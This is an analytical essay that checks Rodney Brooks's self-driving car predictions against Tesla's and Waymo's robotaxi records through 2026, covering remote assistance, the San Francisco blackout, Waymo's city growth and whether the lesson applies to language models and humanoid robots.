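Tesla's safety report lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October. That period covers only the first few million miles, which is too few to show much about rare, serious crashes. NHTSA is auditing Tesla's certification that the Cybercab meets federal standards, and is considering a petition about alleged speeding by the robotaxis in school zones. Early Cybercab passengers complained of long waits and of being dropped in the wrong place, and Brooks makes similar complaints about Waymo.

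Brooks's January verdict has not held up. Tesla now sells rides to the public in cars with nobody at the controls, which also counts against his prediction that only Waymo and Zoox matter in the United States. In July, Brooks agreed to count services with remote operators towards his 50-city prediction, and by that rule Tesla's eight areas in Texas and Florida qualify as driverless service. He can still object that people help the cars from a distance. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports Musk saying that Tesla staff move stuck vehicles remotely. If that means steering them, it goes further than the advice Waymo's staff give.

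### Why did the dates slip?

Musk usually blames regulators. In 2016 he thought the technology was less than two years away, but expected approval to take at least another year because regulators would want billions of miles of data. He has attached similar conditions to many forecasts since. In October 2026 he said the biggest obstacle was foreign governments restricting self-driving cars to protect their own industries, according to IT之家's *马斯克大胆预测：只要不受监管限制，特斯拉终将主导全球客运市场* (2026).

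Regulatory approval is a constraint abroad. Even the supervised version of Full Self-Driving is sold in fewer than twenty markets, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). But regulation doesn't explain the delay in Austin, where Waymo was carrying passengers in 2025 with no one in the front seats while Tesla still used monitors. Lambert says Tesla uses safety drivers in the Bay Area partly by choice, because a system above Level 2 would require it to give the California DMV data it doesn't want to release.

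Two of Musk's other explanations fit the record better. In 2022 he said that solving driving meant getting neural networks and cameras to match or exceed human ability, which was an admission that the technology was not ready. Before the Austin launch he said Tesla was being "super paranoid about safety" and that the date could move. Under Tesla's formal wording, which has long been more cautious than his, full autonomy depends on approval and on reliability far above that of human drivers, shown over billions of miles. Ten million driverless miles is 1% of one billion, although Tesla may also count supervised driving towards the total.

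### Late, or never?

In his running count of years, Brooks doesn't distinguish between missed dates where something came a few months late and those where it never came.

| Goal | Due | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rides in Austin with no employee in the car | June 2025 | January 2026, in some cars |
| Robotaxis in Dallas and Houston | End of 2025 | April 2026 |
| Robotaxis in Miami | End of 2025 | July 2026 |
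| Cybercab in production | 2026 | April 2026, slowly |
| Robotaxis in Phoenix and Las Vegas | End of 2025 | Not yet |
| A million robotaxis | 2020 | Not yet; about 2,000 on the Texas register |
| Owners can sleep while their car drives | 2019 | Not yet |

Every goal that Tesla reached on time or within about seven months dates from 2024 or later and concerns cars that Tesla builds for its own fleet or runs itself in places it has chosen. Tesla has kept none of its older promises, which were about customers' cars or fleets hundreds of times larger. This matters most to the people who paid for Full Self-Driving because of what Musk said about their own cars. All 1.7 million paying users of the software must still supervise it.

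Tesla's newest date for letting customers add their cars to its fleet is the second quarter of 2027. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave it in October 2026 when answering one of shareholders' most popular questions. In July 2025 Musk had said "confidently" that owners would be able to do this during 2026, so the goal has already slipped by several months. It is also narrower than what Tesla first sold, because an owner's car would drive unsupervised only inside the robotaxi zones, as part of a fleet that Tesla manages.

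Tesla also plans to sell Cybercabs to the public. In October it was trying to deliver the first by the end of 2026, and in December Musk said it would sell "a few" that month. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objects that buyers would get neither a steering wheel nor software to replace it. Musk has acknowledged part of the problem, which is that the tools an owner would need to recover a stuck car are unfinished.

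Musk made his broadest forecast at the annual meeting on 3 December 2026, when he said he would be "shocked" if the software did not work everywhere in the world in 2027, according to trend's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026), a report from the Austrian news agency APA. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) gives his confidence as 99% and adds that he grew more cautious minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab. Musk also said that availability would depend on regulators, so he could call the forecast correct at the end of 2027 even if most countries still banned unsupervised Teslas, because the software can work where it is illegal to use. Whether a customer's car drives unsupervised by the end of June 2027 would be a much clearer test.

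## Do these failures show that self-driving forecasts were systematically too optimistic?

Brooks sets Cruise and Tesla beside his slide of executives' forecasts and draws a conclusion about the whole industry. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every forecast on the slide that has fallen due was wrong, and wrong in the same direction.
2. If the forecasters had only been unsure of the date, some of the cars would have arrived on time or early.
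3. So the forecasters shared a mistake. They saw a car drive well, assumed it could soon do everything a driver does, and underestimated how long a working technology takes to spread.
4. People who make similar forecasts about other kinds of AI are probably making the same mistake.

Brooks never spells out the second step, but the argument needs it.

In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks gives several reasons why people are too optimistic about new technology. When we watch a person do one task well, we can usually guess what else that person can do, but the same kind of guess fails for machines. Decades of steady improvement in computer chips have also taught people to expect the same of anything with a computer in it. And people think new technology spreads faster than it does, even when it is only software. Engineers meant IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, to replace the old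 one by about 2003, yet the old one still carried more than half of all traffic in 2024. Brooks also says that people copy each other's optimism because they are afraid of looking stupid later.

### Are the forecasters on the slide typical?

By the count that best fits the slide, 21 dates had passed by January 2026. The chance of missing all 21 would have been about one in two million if each forecast had independently had a 50% chance of being right, but the forecasts were not independent. The executives read the same news, competed with each other and probably relied on the same belief about how fast the software would improve. If that belief was wrong, the slide is closer to one failed forecast than to 21 separate ones.

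The slide is also a poor sample of opinion, because it came from a website that collected predicted dates for driverless cars, and people who expected them to take decades had little reason to announce a date. Most of the forecasters had cars, parts or rides to sell. Some people were doubtful at the time, including the analyst Richard Windsor.

The forecasts were probably not just advertising, which would be weak evidence of what anyone believed. GM put more than $10 billion into Cruise, and companies rarely spend that much on a claim they know to be false.

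Brooks's own record is also some evidence against the advertising theory, though he is only one forecaster. He had no cars to sell and set out to be cautious, yet in January 2026 he judged that his predictions had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He had said that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%.

The slide supports a narrower conclusion than Brooks's. Carmakers, suppliers and ride-hailing companies were too optimistic as a group. Because the slide lists only executives, it doesn't show whether engineers, academics or professional forecasters were equally wrong.

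### How fast has Waymo grown?

| Date | US cities | Rides |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 | 4 million in all of 2024, or about 77,000 a week |
| January 2026 | 5 | |
| February 2026 | 6 | More than 400,000 paid rides a week |
| September 2026 | 14 | About 357,000 a week in California alone |

In January 2026, Brooks thought Waymo had "a good shot" at reaching ten cities by the end of the year. It had passed ten by September, when Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. The trip figure in his title is based on Bloomberg estimates because Waymo does not disclose its current fleet figures.

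Waymo's new cities include Denver, Nashville, San Diego and Tampa, none of which was on the list for 2026 that Brooks gave in January. Denver matters most for his argument because he had pointed out that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow, and it will now have to operate through a Colorado winter. Access was limited at first, but according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could use the service from 14 October. Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) reports that later that month Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to five existing service areas within a week.

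Growth in driverless taxi use has slowed in California, where companies must report their trips. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows passenger travel rising from under half a million miles a month in mid-2024 to nearly five million in September 2025. Ride requests jumped 40% in the last quarter of 2025, to 3.9 million, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, and Waymo fulfilled about 3.7 million of them. Three quarters later it fulfilled 4.08 million, only about 10% more.

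That last figure comes from *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which also reports that September 2026 was Waymo's busiest month in the state, up 50% on a year earlier. But 47.9% of the miles its cars drove that quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. In January 2025, Brooks gave Waymo two years to expand with profitability in sight. Waymo has clearly expanded, but its profitability is harder to judge, and it isn't obvious that a taxi can make money when it drives empty for nearly half its miles.

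The forecasts on the slide still failed, since a service that reached 14 cities in 2026 does not fulfill a promise for 2020. Brooks estimates that by 2024 Waymo had probably spent well over $10 billion over 15 years. Waymo's history fits his view that deployment is slow, but it fits much less well with his dismissal of the safety case. In January 2025 he wrote that the promise of safer driving was not holding up. A year later Waymo reported that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas.

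### What went wrong in the power cut and on the freeways?

On 20 December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars blocked junctions. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some first sent remote staff a request to confirm it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. At about 5 p.m. requests began arriving faster than staff could answer them. Waymo suspended the service an hour later.

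Waymo at first declined to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, in a filing of 30 January, Waymo (2026) told the regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, described three events in which self-driving cars directly affected the fire department's response.

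The power outage is Brooks's best evidence that remote help matters. One car that needs advice is a minor problem, but hundreds that need it at the same moment can jam a city, and a company that staffs for an ordinary evening will have too few people in an emergency. Waymo's remedy was to tell the cars when an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests for help. Brooks objects that this solves the problem by removing a safety check. Most of the requests may also have been unnecessary.

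The freeway problem was about driving. Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May 2026 after several had driven into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In July, Brooks cited the withdrawal as a reason to doubt that Waymo could grow much faster. Waymo began returning to freeways within days, at the end of that month. California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then reached their record in September.

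### Can Waymo reach 50 cities before 2028?

Brooks called his 50-city prediction correct in July, even though he now counted cars with remote staff. He assumed Waymo would finish 2026 with ten cities and then have to grow fivefold in a year.

It had 14 cities in September 2026 and needs 36 more to reach 50 by the end of 2027, or a little over two a month. It added nine in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, it will have 32 by the deadline. If the number of cities instead keeps growing at the same percentage rate as it has since January 2025, when there were three, it will reach 48.

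The count also depends on how cities are defined. Brooks's 2018 prediction referred to 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, but the total of 14 seems to treat the whole San Francisco Bay Area as one city, even though Waymo also serves San Jose, which has more people than San Francisco. Cities served by other companies count too, such as Fort Worth, where Tesla operates. Brooks will probably still be right, but he declared the result early, based on arithmetic that was out of date within six weeks.

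### How often do people help Waymo's cars?

Brooks gave a figure of every one to two miles in January 2025 and every few miles a year later, and named no source for either. The closest published figure, from The New York Times, matches his later wording but is for Cruise, not the company he was describing.

Waymo has not supplied a better number. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued in its reply that the raw number of requests is "not material" because the car resolves the vast majority before anyone answers (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

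The same letter gives enough data to test Brooks's figure. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, and its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is 11,760 hours of assistants' work a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles. If the cars asked for help every one to two miles, each assistant would receive a request every 11 to 21 seconds, too often to study and answer them all. But if the car settled four out of five requests by itself, for example, each assistant would have to answer only about once a minute or less often. Brooks's figure could therefore be right for the requests cars make, but it is very unlikely to be right for the advice people actually give.

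The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) collects a different measure, the "stoppage event", in which a car has stopped and cannot proceed without outside help. Its fleet-wide totals include stops of 30 seconds or more. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, probably using that definition. That is about one every 206 miles, or one every 25 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, although Waymo told the senator that requests per mile had fallen materially over time.

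Brooks's critics often prefer a third measure, miles per disengagement. In calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the commenter bhelkey pointed out that Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024, and argued that a car that needs people so rarely is self-driving. But only switches to manual driving count as disengagements, so a car could get help from remote staff at every junction for a year without recording one.

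| Measure | Miles per event | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks, January 2025 | 1–2 | Remote inputs; no source given |
| Hubbard, from California data | About 206 | Stops where the car needed remote help to go on |
| Disengagements, 2024 | About 10,000 | Switches to manual driving in testing |

### Does remote help make a car less than driverless?

The answer matters most for Brooks's prediction that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off would arrive no earlier than 2032. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service already resembled one in 2024, but says it doesn't fully qualify because people help the cars.

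Brooks has a fair case. In 2017 the companies promised cars that would need no human help, and investors valued them on that basis. In July 2026 he listed three groups of people behind Waymo's service: customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice from remote staff, but Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that one illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

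Brooks goes too far, though, when he says the companies never disclose their remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) points to a detailed account of remote assistance that the company published in 2024. Waymo does keep secret how often its staff assist the cars, but it says they do not steer them. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, which is much closer to the remote driver Brooks ruled out in 2019.

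The user bhelkey objected that Brooks engages in "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering". A year earlier, in the Hacker News thread *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), sashank_1509 had complained that Brooks's standard was so ambiguous that perhaps nothing Waymo did could meet it. Another user, qznc, wanted Brooks to put his predictions on a forecasting site such as Metaculus, where someone else would judge the outcome.

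The complaint about ambiguity is hard to answer because Brooks has never said how much remote help a car can get and still count as self-driving. If one request in 1,000 miles still disqualifies a car, his "no earlier than" dates can't be proved wrong while any robotaxi company employs a remote assistant, and no sensible company would stop employing them altogether. A car that occasionally gets remote help can still be driving itself, just as a pilot who gets help from ground staff is still flying the plane.

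Brooks has a better defence in the wording of his prediction, though he makes less of it. He defined "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off as what Uber and ordinary taxis already offered in 2018. Waymo chooses where to stop. It sometimes leaves him half a block from home in the rain, and in 2025 it rarely dropped him at his door. So one can reasonably say, without any argument about remote staff, that Waymo has not quite delivered the service he predicted for no earlier than 2032. But for Waymo to have come that close in 2024 is still a bad result for a prediction that ruled out anything of the kind before 2032.

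### Does the lesson carry over to language models and humanoid robots?

Brooks tells readers to remember driverless cars when they hear that language models will soon take large numbers of jobs, or that cheap humanoid robots will learn any manual task. His older examples include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because software would be better than them within five years. In 2025 Brooks wrote that the world needed more radiologists than ever.

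The comparison works only where the same things cause the delay, and for humanoid robots most of them do. A robot that walks around people has to fail safely, but cutting the power to one that balances on two legs may make it fall on someone. Brooks also says that whenever companies show their robots handling objects in front of an audience, a person is controlling them remotely. One chief executive has nevertheless forecast humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030. One difference from 2017 is that several founders of humanoid companies were publicly playing down the hype by December 2025.

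Language models are a weaker match for self-driving cars because a driving error can kill someone, while a programmer can test bad code and throw it away. Brooks's example of slow software adoption, IPv6, needed thousands of networks to change together, but one person can start using a chatbot alone. His pessimism has also misled him here. In January 2024, in a passage that Hiltzik quotes, he told readers to get their "thick coats" because another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might come soon. Two years later he described billions of dollars flowing into humanoid start-ups.

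The analogy fits coding worst, and Brooks partly accepts this. When he first used ChatGPT, he asked for help with a compiler, and it gave him detailed instructions for library functions that did not exist. On 1 January 2026 he wrote that coding assistants had evolved rapidly over the previous year or so and had made "real progress", though in a narrow field. He credits the controls that companies build around the models more than the models themselves. The progress reached users quickly. A programmer can adopt a new assistant in an afternoon, whereas Waymo needed a state regulator's approval before it could open in San Diego.
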